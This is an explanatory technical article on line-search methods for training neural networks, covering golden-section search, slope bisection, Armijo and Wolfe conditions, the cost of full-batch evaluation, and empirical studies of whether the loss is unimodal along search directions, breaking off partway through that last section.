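# Line searches for machine learning: why the unimodality assumption fails for mini-batch losses

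## What does a line search do, and when does it need a unimodal loss?

A line search chooses the step length in an iterative optimization algorithm. At each iteration, the algorithm picks a direction, and the line search evaluates the objective function at one or more points along that direction to decide how far to move. In machine learning, the objective is the loss, which measures how badly a model fits its data, and training a neural network means adjusting the model's parameters until the loss is low. A step that is too long can overshoot the low region and increase the loss, while steps that are too short make training slow.

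Some line searches shrink an interval around the lowest point, and they rely on the loss being unimodal, meaning it has only one minimum in that interval. Others look only for a sufficient drop in the loss and need much weaker assumptions. Papers on neural networks sometimes confuse the two kinds.

### The loss along a line

Write x for the parameters, collected into one long list of numbers, and ℓᵢ(x) for the loss on the i-th of N training examples. The full-batch loss is the average over the whole training set:

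L(x) = (1/N) · (sum of ℓᵢ(x) over all N examples).

The mini-batch loss is the same average over a small random sample B of the training set:

L_B(x) = (1/|B|) · (sum of ℓᵢ(x) over the examples in B).

Practitioners nearly always train on mini-batches because the full-batch loss takes too long to compute at every step. The mathematics of a line search is the same for the mini-batch and full-batch losses, as long as every evaluation in the search uses the same examples.

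The gradient ∇L(x) lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter and points in the direction of steepest increase. The search direction d is the direction in which the algorithm is about to move the parameters, often the negative gradient −∇L(x). A step replaces x by x + αd, where the positive number α is the step size; machine-learning practitioners call it the learning rate. Once x and d are settled, α is the only thing left to vary, and the loss along the line is a function of one variable:

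F(α) = L(x + αd).

In *Investigating the interaction between gradient-only line searches and different activation functions*, Kafka and Wilke (2020) build the same one-variable function for network training. Other accounts of line searches use it too, under various letters. F can be drawn as a curve on paper even when the network has millions of parameters. Computing each point on the curve takes one pass of the data through the network.

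The slope of this curve is the directional derivative, F′(α) = d · ∇L(x + αd), the dot product of the search direction and the gradient at the new point. If F′(0) is negative, the loss falls at first as the parameters move along d, and d is called a descent direction. If d = −∇L(x), then F′(0) = −‖∇L(x)‖², so the negative gradient is a descent direction whenever the gradient is nonzero.

A one-parameter model is enough to see the machinery work. Let L(x) = ½x² and start at x = 1. The gradient there is 1, so the search direction is −1, and

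F(α) = L(1 − α) = ½(α − 1)².

The curve starts at F(0) = 0.5 with slope F′(0) = −1 and reaches its lowest point at α = 1.

### Unimodal is weaker than convex

A function is strictly unimodal on an interval [a, b] if it strictly decreases from a to some point m in the interval and strictly increases from m to b. The point m can be an endpoint, in which case the function only rises or only falls. Definitions vary, and *In Ratio Section Method and Algorithms for Minimizing Unimodal Functions* (Kodnyanko, 2025) allows a whole segment of points to share the minimum value.

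Convexity is a stronger demand. A function is convex if the straight chord between any two points of its graph never dips below the graph, or, for a smooth function, if its slope never decreases. The parabola ½(α − 1)² is both convex and unimodal. The curve

G(α) = 1 − exp(−(α − 1)²)

is unimodal on [0, 3] and not convex. Its slope is 2(α − 1)·exp(−(α − 1)²), which is negative before α = 1 and positive after it, so there is exactly one minimum. But the curve flattens out as it climbs. At α = 2 it stands at 0.632 and at α = 3 at 0.982, so the chord between them passes through 0.807 at the halfway mark, while the curve itself is already at 0.895. As Vu-Quoc and Humer (2023), in *Deep Learning Applied to Computational Mechanics*, note in a long review, interval-shrinking searches work on curves like G as well as on convex ones, because they need only unimodality.

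An average of convex functions is convex, but an average of unimodal functions need not be unimodal. For example, the average of G and a copy of G shifted three units to the right has one minimum near α = 1 and another near α = 4. So even if the loss on every training example had only one minimum along the line, the average loss could have several.

### Golden-section search

The best-known interval-shrinking method goes back to the statistician Jack Kiefer's *Sequential minimax search for a maximum* (1953). Kiefer's method looks for the peak of a curve, and turning the curve upside down makes it a search for the minimum. According to Oliver and Wilde's *Symmetric Sequential Minimax Search for a Maximum*, if a function has a single peak on a finite interval, the method makes the final interval that is certain to contain the peak as small as possible, wherever the peak is. Golden-section search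 is the limit of Kiefer's procedure as the number of evaluations grows.

The search compares the values of F at two points p < q inside [a, b]. If F(p) < F(q), the minimum cannot lie to the right of q, because then both points would be on the descending side and F(p) would be larger than F(q). The minimum therefore lies in [a, q], and the search can discard everything beyond q. If F(p) > F(q), the same argument in reverse lets the search discard everything before p.

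When a strictly unimodal function has equal values at the two test points, F(p) = F(q), p is on the descending side and q on the ascending side. The minimum is therefore between them, and the search keeps it whichever end of the interval it discards. BYU's lab sheet *One-dimensional Optimization* warns that unimodality guarantees nothing about where the minimum lies in this case, which is too pessimistic for a strictly unimodal function. The warning would apply to a curve with a flat shelf partway down the slope, but both strict unimodality and Kodnyanko's looser definition rule out such a curve.

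The method gets its name from the spacing of p and q. Suppose each comparison keeps a fraction r of the interval, with p at fraction 1 − r and q at fraction r. If the search keeps the left part, p is still inside it, and its value can be reused if p lies exactly where the new q should go. The new q belongs at fraction r of an interval of length r, so this requires 1 − r = r². The positive solution is r = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. With this spacing, every comparison after the first needs only one new evaluation.

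On F(α) = ½(α − 1)² and the interval [0, 3], the search runs as follows.

| Interval | Left point and its loss | Right point and its loss | Part that goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 3] | 1.146: 0.011 | 1.854: 0.365 | right end |
| [0, 1.854] | 0.708: 0.043 | 1.146: 0.011 | left end |
| [0.708, 1.854] | 1.146: 0.011 | 1.416: 0.087 | right end |
| [0.708, 1.416] | 0.979: 0.0002 | 1.146: 0.011 | right end |

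After four comparisons and five evaluations, the search has narrowed the interval containing the minimum at α = 1 to [0.708, 1.146]. Each comparison multiplies the interval's width by 0.618, so reaching a width of 0.01 takes 12 comparisons and 13 evaluations. Kodnyanko ran golden-section search to a tighter tolerance of 10⁻⁵ on fourteen test curves that were neither monotone nor flat at the bottom. It needed between 27 and 33 evaluations on thirteen of them and 51 on the other. For a neural network, that would be about thirty passes through the data to choose a single step.

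### The same rule on a curve with two minima

Now take a curve that breaks the assumption:

H(α) = (α − 1)²(α − 2.5)² − 0.1α + 0.3.

On [0, 3], H has a minimum of 0.199 near α = 1.02 and a much lower one of 0.049 near α = 2.52, with a hump between them. Golden-section search starts at the same two points as before and finds H(1.146) = 0.224 and H(1.854) = 0.419. Because the left value is lower, the search permanently discards everything to the right of 1.854, including the better minimum. It then compares H(0.708) = 0.503 with H(1.146) = 0.224, discards everything to the left of 0.708, and converges to the minimum near 1.02.

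Widening the initial interval to [0, 3.5] changes the outcome. The first two points are then 1.337 and 2.163, with losses 0.320 and 0.237, so the search discards everything to the left of 1.337 and finishes at 2.52. The curve is the same in both runs, so the minimum the search finds depends on where the first two points fall.

*Online minimum search for Brownian motion and the Cauchy process* (2023) separates the two parts of the argument. If F is continuous and F(p) < F(q), then F has a lowest point on [a, q], and that point cannot be q, because F(p) is lower. This holds without unimodality, so golden-section search on a continuous curve that is higher at both ends than at some point in between still closes in on a local minimum. Unimodality guarantees that the minimum of the part that was kept is also the minimum of the whole interval.

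Unimodality also depends on the interval. H is strictly unimodal on [0, 1.7] and on [1.75, 3]. Practical searches therefore often begin with a bracketing phase, which looks for an interval containing a point where the function is lower than at both ends. Such an interval must contain a local minimum, but it may contain more than one.

### Bisection on the slope

If the directional derivative is available, the search needs only one point per step to choose which half of the interval to keep. It starts with an interval where the slope is negative at the left end and positive at the right end, and evaluates the slope at the midpoint. A positive slope there means the curve is already rising, so the search keeps the left half. If the slope is negative, it keeps the right half.

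The parabola has slope F′(α) = α − 1. On [0, 3], the midpoint 1.5 has slope 0.5, which leaves [0, 1.5]. The midpoint 0.75 has slope −0.25, which leaves [0.75, 1.5], and the midpoint 1.125 has slope 0.125, which leaves [0.75, 1.125]. Each slope evaluation halves the interval, so nine are enough to reach a length of 0.01, compared with thirteen loss evaluations for golden-section search. A slope evaluation takes more compute than a loss evaluation, though, because computing a network's gradient requires a backward pass as well as a forward one.

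Bisection can also lose the better minimum. On the two-minima curve H, the slope at 1.5 is 0.4, so the search keeps [0, 1.5] and discards the minimum at 2.52. Without unimodality, bisection can still guarantee a local minimum if the slope is continuous, starts negative and ends positive. By the intermediate value theorem, such a slope must cross zero from below somewhere, and that crossing is a local minimum.

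When either search succeeds, it reaches a minimum along the line, where F′(α) = 0, so the gradient at the new point is perpendicular to the direction just travelled. If the next search direction is the new negative gradient, it is at a right angle to the previous one. Chae and Wilke (2019), in *Empirical study towards understanding line search approximations for training neural networks*, ran golden-section search on networks with a fixed set of 10,000 images from the CIFAR-10 classification dataset, and successive search directions met at 90° every time. This confirms that the search works on a real network when the data do not change. The right angles are only weak evidence that the loss is unimodal, because any local minimum along the line, good or bad, produces them.

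### Armijo backtracking

General-purpose optimizers have mostly replaced exact searches of this kind with ones that take less computation. Nocedal and Wright explain why in *Line Search Methods*, a chapter of their textbook *Numerical Optimization*. The ideal step size would be the global minimizer of F, but finding it generally takes too much computation, and finding even a local minimizer to moderate precision usually takes too many evaluations. A precise minimizer along one line is also of little use, because the algorithm chooses a new direction after each step.

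An inexact search therefore asks for a good enough step. The obvious test, that the loss should fall at all, is too weak. Nocedal and Wright give a sequence of iterates with losses 5, 5/2, 5/3, 5/4 and so on, which falls at every step and approaches 0 although the function's minimum is −1. The Armijo condition, which the mathematician Larry Armijo published in 1966, asks for a drop in proportion to the step:

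F(α) ≤ F(0) + c·α·F′(0), with c between 0 and 1.

If the curve continued in a straight line at its initial slope, a step α would lower the loss by α·|F′(0)|. The condition accepts any step that achieves at least a fraction c of that drop. A common value for c is 10⁻⁴, which is lenient.

Backtracking finds a step size that satisfies the condition by starting with a large one and multiplying it by a factor ρ below 1 until the condition holds. On the parabola, the condition is ½(α − 1)² ≤ ½ − cα, which simplifies to α ≤ 2(1 − c). With c = 0.1, every step size up to 1.8 passes. Starting from 3 with ρ = ½, the search rejects 3, where the loss is 2, and accepts 1.5, where the loss is 0.125. The accepted step overshoots the minimum by 0.5 but still reduces the loss by three quarters, using two trial evaluations.

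Backtracking always stops because the curve near α = 0 is almost a straight line with slope F′(0). The test line has slope c·F′(0), which is less steep because c is below 1, so the curve lies beneath it for all small enough α. This argument requires only that F has a negative slope at α = 0, whatever the curve does further out and however many minima it has. On the two-minima curve, with H(0) = 6.55 and H′(0) = −17.6, backtracking from α = 3 with c = 0.1 accepts the first trial because the loss there is 1.0, below the threshold of 1.27. The accepted point is not near the bottom of either valley, but its loss is far enough below H(0) to meet the condition.

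The step size also has a lower bound if the slope of F changes by at most K per unit of α. In that case, F(α) ≤ F(0) + αF′(0) + ½Kα², so every step size up to 2(1 − c)·|F′(0)|/K satisfies the sufficient-decrease condition. Since backtracking stops at the first step size that satisfies the condition, it returns either the initial trial or a step of at least 2ρ(1 − c)·|F′(0)|/K.

F(0) and F(α) must be values of the same function. This requirement is easy to overlook because classical optimization always meets it. If a new mini-batch replaces the old one between the two evaluations, the inequality compares points on two different curves, and the argument for stopping no longer holds.

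### The Wolfe conditions

Armijo's condition has no objection to very small steps. Gleich (2026), in *Line Search and the Wolfe Conditions*, illustrates the danger with a quadratic: steps of size ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on can all pass the test and never get to the minimum. Backtracking avoids this by starting large. Other searches add a second requirement, the curvature condition, that the slope at the new point has flattened by some minimum amount. If the curve is still falling steeply there, a longer step would have gained more. The two together are the Wolfe conditions:

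F(α) ≤ F(0) + c₁·α·F′(0),

F′(α) ≥ c₂·F′(0), with 0 < c₁ < c₂ < 1.

These are the weak Wolfe conditions, and they allow a steeply positive slope at the new point. The strong Wolfe conditions replace the second line with |F′(α)| ≤ c₂·|F′(0)|, which also rules out points far up the opposite side.

On the parabola, the weak curvature condition becomes α ≥ 1 − c₂ and the strong one becomes |α − 1| ≤ c₂. With c₁ = 10⁻⁴, the Armijo condition allows step sizes up to 1.9998. Nocedal and Wright give c₂ = 0.9 as typical for Newton-type methods, which also use curvature to choose the direction. The weak conditions then accept step sizes from 0.1 to 1.9998, and the strong ones from 0.1 to 1.9. Nocedal and Wright give c₂ = 0.1 for the nonlinear conjugate gradient method. With this smaller value, the strong conditions accept only 0.9 to 1.1, so the search is close to exact.

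If c₁ is not less than c₂, there may be no step that satisfies both conditions. With c₁ = 0.9 and c₂ = 0.5, Armijo's condition on the parabola requires α ≤ 0.2 and the curvature condition requires α ≥ 0.5, so no step qualifies. A worked course solution, the University of Waterloo's *Problem 3.2*, gives the similar parabola (α − 2)² as a case where reversing the order can rule out every step.

If 0 < c₁ < c₂ < 1, an acceptable step always exists when F is continuously differentiable, initially decreasing, and bounded below. Nocedal and Wright prove this by noting that the test line F(0) + c₁αF′(0) falls without limit while F does not, so the two must cross. By the mean value theorem, the slope of F equals c₁F′(0) at some point before the first crossing. This slope is less steep than c₂F′(0), so that point meets both conditions, in their weak and strong forms. The usual training losses, squared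 error and cross-entropy, are bounded below by zero. They may not be continuously differentiable, however, since networks with the popular ReLU activation have kinks in their loss. The proof makes no assumption about the number of minima.

The convergence guarantees for a whole run of the algorithm do not require unimodality either. For a function with a lower bound and a gradient that changes at a limited rate, Nocedal and Wright prove that Wolfe steps drive the gradient to zero, provided the search directions do not approach perpendicular to it. The gradient is zero at any stationary point, where the loss is locally flat, so this does not guarantee the lowest loss. *Yau's Affine Normal Descent* (2026) proves convergence of the gradient on general nonconvex functions for a new choice of search direction with a strong Wolfe search. It also proves a faster, geometric rate for Armijo backtracking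 under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which requires the squared gradient to be at least a fixed positive multiple of the gap between the loss and its minimum. Functions that satisfy this inequality can be far from unimodal along a line. For example, the two-parameter loss (y − sin x)² satisfies it, but along the line y = 0 the loss equals sin²x, which has a minimum at every multiple of π.

### Which searches need what

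| Search | What it evaluates | What it needs to do its job | What unimodality adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden-section | the loss at one new point per step | a fixed, continuous curve with a low point inside the interval | the result is the minimum of the whole interval |
| Bisection on the slope | the directional derivative at the midpoint | a fixed curve with a continuous slope, negative at the left end and positive at the right | the result is the minimum of the whole interval |
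| Armijo backtracking | the loss at each trial, and the slope at the start | a fixed curve that is smooth at the start, and a descent direction | nothing |
| Wolfe search | the loss and the slope at each trial | a fixed, smooth curve with a lower bound, and a descent direction | nothing |

Machine-learning papers often state this requirement too broadly. *GOALS* (Chae, Wilke and Kafka, 2021), which proposes a line search for mini-batch training, states that line searches work only if the loss is convex or unimodal within the interval they search. This is correct as a condition for golden-section search to return the true minimum of its interval, although "convex" adds almost nothing. It is wrong about line searches in general, because the standard textbook methods, Armijo backtracking and the Wolfe conditions, assume neither convexity nor unimodality. *GOALS* itself bases its bracketing strategy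 on a modified strong Wolfe condition.

Chae and colleagues make a stronger case about mini-batches, because drawing new examples between evaluations changes the loss curve during the search, and every search in the table needs a fixed curve. They also say that full-batch training would satisfy the requirement of a convex or unimodal loss. That does not follow from the definition of the full-batch loss, because an average of unimodal functions need not be unimodal. Only measurements on real networks can show whether the claim holds.

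## Why not compute the loss on the whole training set?

The full-batch loss involves no random sample, so it gives a line search the fixed curve it needs. Papers on line searches for neural networks usually rule it out on practical grounds. Chae and colleagues call its "computational and memory requirements" untenable, citing the limited memory of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train most networks. Kafka and Wilke (2020), in *Gradient-only line searches*, call evaluating the full-batch loss "infeasible" because datasets have outgrown the memory of individual machines. Computing time is a strong reason to avoid the full-batch loss, but memory is a weak one.

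### What fills a GPU's memory

The PyTorch tutorial *How to save memory by fusing the optimizer step* (2023) lists the main contents of a GPU's memory during training, including the network's parameters, the gradient, and the state of the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into steps. The gradient has one number per parameter. Adam, a popular optimizer, keeps two running averages for every parameter, so its state is twice the size of the parameters. None of these grows with the number of examples in a batch.

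The fourth item, the activations, does grow in proportion to the batch size, because each example has its own. Activations are the outputs of the network's layers, and the backward pass needs them. Suppose a layer multiplies its input b by a parameter matrix W to produce a = Wb. The gradient of the loss with respect to W is then the gradient with respect to a, multiplied by b. The backward pass runs from the last layer to the first, so the GPU must keep each layer's input until the pass reaches that layer.

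Evaluating the loss without its gradient takes much less memory. Morlier, Symons and colleagues (2026) point out in *MONET* that when a network is only making predictions, a layer's output is of little use once the following layers have been computed. The same is true of a trial evaluation in golden-section search or Armijo backtracking, which needs only the loss.

A full training set does not fit in GPU memory as a single batch. In PyTorch's tutorial, a large vision transformer, a type of image-recognition network, processes one image of 224 × 224 pixels using about 1.2 GB for parameters, 1.2 GB for the gradient, 2.4 GB for Adam's state and 0.4 GB for activations. Activation memory grows with the number of images, so 128 images would need about 50 GB for activations and 50,000 images about 20,000 GB, which is 250 times the memory of an 80 GB Nvidia H100. According to *HyperOffload* (2026),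 a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters needs about 60 GB for the activations of 32 text sequences. Storing only some activations and recomputing the rest during the backward pass reduces that to about 8 GB, but the total still grows with the batch.

### Gradient accumulation

It does not have to go through as one block. The full-batch loss is an average over examples, so its gradient is an average too, and a GPU can add it up in pieces. If the mini-batches B₁, …, B_K together contain every training example exactly once, then

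∇L(x) = (1/N) · (sum of |B_k| · ∇L_{B_k}(x) over all K mini-batches).

The GPU computes the gradient on one mini-batch at a time, adds it to a running total and frees the activations before starting the next. The parameters don't change until the last mini-batch is done. Practitioners call this gradient accumulation. The running total is no larger than one gradient, and Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on many GPUs, notes that memory use stays constant however large the batch becomes. The full-batch loss accumulates in the same way, with a single number as the running total.

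The factor |B_k| matters when the mini-batches differ in size. If three examples have gradients 1, 2 and 6, and one mini-batch contains the first two examples and the other contains the third, the mini-batch gradients are 1.5 and 6. Their plain average is 3.75, but their average weighted by mini-batch size is 3, the correct average over the three examples.

Accumulation is routine in language-model training. In Hugging Face's worked example, a GPU has room for only two sequences of about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the intended batch is 1,024 sequences. To reach that size, each of 128 GPUs processes four batches of two before updating the parameters. *Increasing Batch Size Improves Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum* (2025) caps its batches at 1,024 images to imitate GPU memory limits, which is odd because accumulation allows batches larger than a GPU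 can process at once.

The model and at least one example still have to fit in GPU memory. *MegaTrain* (2026) counts at least 12 bytes per parameter for the parameters, gradients and Adam state, or 840 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters. Engineers split such models across GPUs or move parts of them to ordinary memory. The same limits apply to a mini-batch of one example, so they are no argument against full batches in particular.

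Many image networks use batch normalization, which rescales activations by their mean and spread across the batch. The loss on one image therefore depends on which other images share its batch, and regrouping the images slightly changes the full-batch loss. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, avoided this by assigning every image permanently to a block of 128. When they computed the accumulated gradient twice at the same parameters, the results differed by a relative error of about 3 × 10⁻⁷, from the GPU's rounding, while the gradients of two random mini-batches of 128 differed by about 0.05. The rounding error is small enough that a line search can treat the full-batch loss as a fixed curve.

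### What a search would cost on CIFAR-10

The serious objection to using the whole training set is the amount of computation. *Deep Learning* (2018), an introduction for applied mathematicians, does not mention memory, but it points out that computing the full gradient at every iteration can be prohibitively slow when there are many parameters and training points.

CIFAR-10, the image dataset from the previous section, has 50,000 training images. Stored at one byte per color value, they take up about 154 MB, so the data themselves fit on any modern GPU. In batches of 128, they make 391 mini-batches. A single step with the full-batch gradient therefore takes about as much computing as 391 ordinary training steps, or one epoch (a full pass through the training set).

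A line search also requires trial evaluations. A forward pass on one mini-batch counts as 1 unit, and a gradient, which also needs a backward pass, counts as 2. On real hardware the backward pass often takes longer than the forward pass, which would make searches that use only loss values look slightly better. Computing the gradient at the starting point also gives the loss there, so that loss adds nothing to the count. For golden-section search and bisection, the counts are the 13 loss evaluations and 9 slope evaluations, respectively, that they needed on the parabola.

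| One step with | Units on a mini-batch | Units on the full batch | Ordinary steps for the same compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| no search | 2 | 782 | 391 |
| Armijo backtracking, two trials | 4 | 1,564 | 782 |
| Wolfe search, two trials | 6 | 2,346 | 1,173 |
| golden-section search | 15 | 5,865 | 2,933 |
| bisection on the slope | 20 | 7,820 | 3,910 |

The short Armijo search multiplies the computation per step by 2, and golden-section search by 7.5, on both mini-batches and the full batch. Using the full batch multiplies it by a further 391. A Wolfe search on the full batch can save some computation because the gradient at the accepted point is also the gradient that the next step starts from. From the second step on, each step takes 1,564 units, the same as with Armijo. A mini-batch search loses this saving when the next step draws new examples.

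In 300 epochs, a common length for training on CIFAR-10, mini-batch training takes about 117,000 steps. Full-batch training takes 300 steps without a line search, 150 with two-trial Armijo backtracking, and 40 with golden-section search. A line search would have to choose extraordinarily good steps to make up that difference.

Using more GPUs shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. With 391 GPUs, each could process one mini-batch, and the full gradient would take roughly as long as one ordinary step plus communication. But those GPUs could be put to better use, because larger batches bring diminishing returns. Quadrupling a mini-batch quadruples the computation but only halves the typical sampling error of its gradient. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes training chemistry models on up to 512 GPUs with gradient accumulation.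 The training loss stopped improving once batches exceeded 16,000 samples, even though the hardware could handle larger ones.

### Language models: one gradient for the price of the run

The objection is much stronger in language-model pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, because developers typically show the model most of its text only once. Hugging Face reports that a DeepSeek model was trained on about 14 trillion tokens in batches of about 60 million, or roughly 233,000 steps. Meta's earlier Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens in batches of about 4 million, or 350,000 steps, according to the same source.

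If those 14 trillion tokens are the training set, one full-batch gradient for the DeepSeek model would take as much computing as the whole run and would update the parameters only once. Armijo backtracking with two trials would double the computing, and golden-section search would raise it to 7.5 complete runs for a single step. The limit is computing rather than memory. A batch of 60 million tokens is already far too large for one GPU, and as *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) explains, developers assemble such batches from small ones through accumulation and parallel workers. They could accumulate gradients over all 14 trillion tokens in the same way, but that would use up the computing available for training.

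### A network trained on full batches

Full-batch training is feasible on small datasets. To test whether the randomness of mini-batches is what makes neural networks perform well on new data, Geiping and colleagues removed it when training a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Their full-batch runs accumulated gradients over all the blocks of the training set before every step. They compared these runs with a well-tuned run of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual mini-batch method, with batches of 128.

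| Training | Updates | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, 300 epochs | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, ten times longer, gentler learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same with a gradient penalty and a doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |

The first two rows are the cleanest evidence for the computing-time objection, because they show a 20-point gap after the same number of passes through the data. Only part of this gap comes from using settings chosen for SGD, since 300 full-batch steps with clipping and the penalty still reached only 86.28%.

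Clipping shortens any gradient longer than a limit, here 0.25, and it reduced sudden spikes in the loss. The penalty favors parameters at which every block of 128 images has a small gradient, which imitates a known side effect of mini-batch training. Computing the penalty over blocks of 32 images instead raised accuracy to 95.68%, matching SGD. The same method matched or beat SGD on a ResNet-50, a ResNet-152 and a DenseNet-121, and came within about half a percentage point of SGD on a VGG-16 after one adjustment to the clipping limit.

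The winning runs made ten times as many passes through the data as SGD, and the penalty needed an extra forward and backward pass at each step, so they took about twenty times as much computation in total. Each experiment took 16 to 32 GPU-hours on Nvidia V100 cards with 16 GB of memory. A 16 GB card therefore has enough memory to compute a gradient over 50,000 images for networks of this size.

All of these runs used a preset learning rate schedule instead of a line search. One run with the penalty took 3 hours and 14 minutes on eight GPUs, or about 26 GPU-hours. By the unit count above, a 13-evaluation golden-section search at each of the 3,000 steps would have added roughly 84 GPU-hours.

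A further problem for a line search is that the training program in the runs above randomly flipped and cropped each image, so even the full-batch loss changed from one pass to the next. Geiping and colleagues also trained without any randomness. On the original images, full-batch training reached 89.17%, against 90.07% for SGD with a retuned learning rate. When they instead made ten randomly altered copies of every image in advance and kept them fixed, full-batch training reached 95.11% in a single run, against 95.20% for SGD. With these fixed copies, a line search would have the same loss function throughout training, but each full-batch step takes ten times as much computation as one on the original images. Geiping and colleagues explicitly do not recommend this approach as a practical method, and their results concern image classifiers on one small dataset.

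Studying the full-batch loss takes far less computing than training on it. Evaluating it at 100 points along one search direction on CIFAR-10 takes 39,100 units, as much as 50 ordinary epochs, so researchers can draw the curve and count its minima.

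## Is the full-batch loss unimodal along a search direction?

The full-batch loss can have two minima along a search direction even in a network with only two weights, contrary to the claim by Chae and colleagues that full-batch training would satisfy the unimodality assumption. Over the length of an ordinary training step, however, the loss usually has one minimum and looks much like a parabola, at least on the small image classifiers that researchers have measured closely.

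### Two weights, two minima

Take the model y = w₁·w₂·x, which has one weight in each of two layers and no activation function. If every training example has a target equal to its input, the squared error over the whole training set is proportional to

L(w₁, w₂) = (w₁w₂ − 1)².

Every mini-batch loss is a multiple of the same function, so sampling does not affect what follows. Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, used this model as a simplified version of real network training.

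At the point (−2, −2), the derivative with respect to w₁ is 2(w₁w₂ − 1)w₂ = 2 · 3 · (−2) = −12, and the derivative with respect to w₂ is the same. The negative gradient is therefore (12, 12). Along that direction both weights equal −2 + 12α, and the loss along the line is

F(α) = ((−2 + 12α)² − 1)².

| α | Weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−2, −2) | 9 |
| 1/12 | (−1, −1) | 0 |
| 1/6 | (0, 0) | 1 |
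| 1/4 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| 1/3 | (2, 2) | 9 |

The line passes through two minima with a hump between them. The loss is strictly unimodal on [0, 1/6], but on longer intervals the result of golden-section search again depends on where the interval ends. The search finds the first minimum on [0, 0.5] and the second on [0, 0.7]. Either result is harmless here because both minima have zero loss.

How common such lines are depends on where the search starts. From a point (a, b), the negative gradient leads through the weights (a − sb, b − sa), where s = 2(ab − 1)α. The loss is zero wherever

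ab·s² − (a² + b²)·s + (ab − 1) = 0.

If ab is greater than 1, both solutions lie ahead of the starting point, so every line from such a point crosses two minima. If ab is between 0 and 1, one solution lies behind the starting point and the search reaches only the other. With a chain of D layers of one weight each, the squared error along a line is a polynomial of degree 2D in α, which can have up to D minima.

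The example also shows that a loss can be non-convex around a point and still curve upward along the search direction. At (−2, −2), the curvature is 22 along the search direction (1, 1) and −6 along (1, −1).

### The line from initialization to solution

Goodfellow and colleagues also evaluated the loss on the whole training set along the straight line between a network's parameters before and after training. Most of the curves were smooth and nearly convex, and on one network a finer grid of 200 points showed no bumps that the coarser grid had missed. They concluded that a single coarse line search could accomplish most of the training if one knew the right direction.

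They also found exceptions. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 had a low barrier near its starting point, and a generative model had a second minimum with a high loss. The line between two separately trained solutions also crossed a barrier, as the line from (−1, −1) to (1, 1) does in the two-weight model.

The near-convex shape did not carry over to larger networks. In *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, Frankle (2020) found that the line-search conclusion held only on MNIST, a small dataset of handwritten digits. The loss stayed on a plateau until close to the solution for CIFAR-10 networks, and until the solution itself for a ResNet-50 on the much larger ImageNet dataset.

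*Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning* (Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky, 2024) tested a related property on GPT-2. If the loss is convex, its slope at any point toward the final solution must be steep enough to account for the remaining drop in loss. Tran et al. summed these slopes over a training run, using large batches to approximate the full loss where necessary. The sum had the wrong sign, which means that at some points in training the loss was not unimodal along the line to the final solution, because it rose before falling to a lower value.

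A line search, however, evaluates the loss along the direction of the next update. It can't use this kind of line, because drawing it requires the trained network.

### Lines between consecutive steps

In *A Walk with SGD* (2018), Xing, Arpit and colleagues trained networks with mini-batches, but after each update they evaluated the loss on the full dataset at ten points on the line between the old parameters and the new ones. The curves were roughly convex, usually with a minimum between the two ends. They then counted how many updates in each 450-update epoch crossed a barrier, meaning that some point in between had a higher loss than both ends.

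| Network and dataset | Epoch 1 | Epoch 10 | Epoch 25 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 13 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 23 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0 | 3 | 5 | not run |

A barrier rules out unimodality, because a unimodal curve cannot be higher in the middle than at both ends. Late in training, about 5% of the ResNet-56 updates therefore broke the assumption, although the barriers were low compared with the loss. This count is a lower limit, because some humps don't register as barriers. On the two-weight line, an update from α = 0 to α = 1/4 would cross two minima, but the hump at α = 1/6 would not count as a barrier because its loss is 1 and the starting loss is 9. Ten points per update can also miss a narrow bump.

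Mutschler and Zell (2020) measured the loss more densely in *A Straightforward Line Search Approach on the Expected Empirical Loss*. During one training run of a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, they evaluated every mini-batch at 50 points along each line. The average over all mini-batches had a simple shape that a low-order polynomial could match, and it changed little from one line to the next. This is weak evidence because it comes from one run of one network, but their next study was much larger.

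### Ten thousand lines through a ResNet-20

Mutschler and Zell (2021), in *Empirically explaining SGD from a line search perspective*, trained a ResNet-20, a small image classifier, for 10,000 steps with batches of 128. At every step they measured the full-batch loss at 167 points along the update direction, which took 1.67 million passes through the training set. They used only 8% of CIFAR-10, or 4,000 images, to keep the computation for one training run under three weeks. They did this for SGD without momentum and with momentum, where each step follows a running average of past gradients. They repeated the analysis on a ResNet-18 and a MobileNetV2.

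They scaled each search direction to length 1, so α is the distance the parameters travel. The 167 points covered values of α from −0.5 to 0.5. An SGD step with learning rate λ corresponds to α = λ‖∇L_B‖, where B is the mini-batch used to compute the direction.

#### The shape of the curves

A parabola fitted the full-batch loss with a low error on every line. The curvature of the fitted parabolas rose sharply in the first few steps and then fell as training went on, while their slope at the start of each line stayed roughly constant. A parabola with initial slope −p and curvature k has its minimum at α = p/k, so the minimum moves further out as the curvature falls.

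A good parabolic fit does not quite prove that the loss is unimodal. If the loss is never more than e away from a parabola, any false dip on the way down is at most 2e deep. Mutschler and Zell report the mean error along each line rather than the largest one, so a small, narrow bump could still exist, and their grid would miss anything narrower than its spacing of 0.006. An interval search for a step size would lose little by getting caught in such a small bump, unless the bump was on the steep part of the curve far from the minimum.

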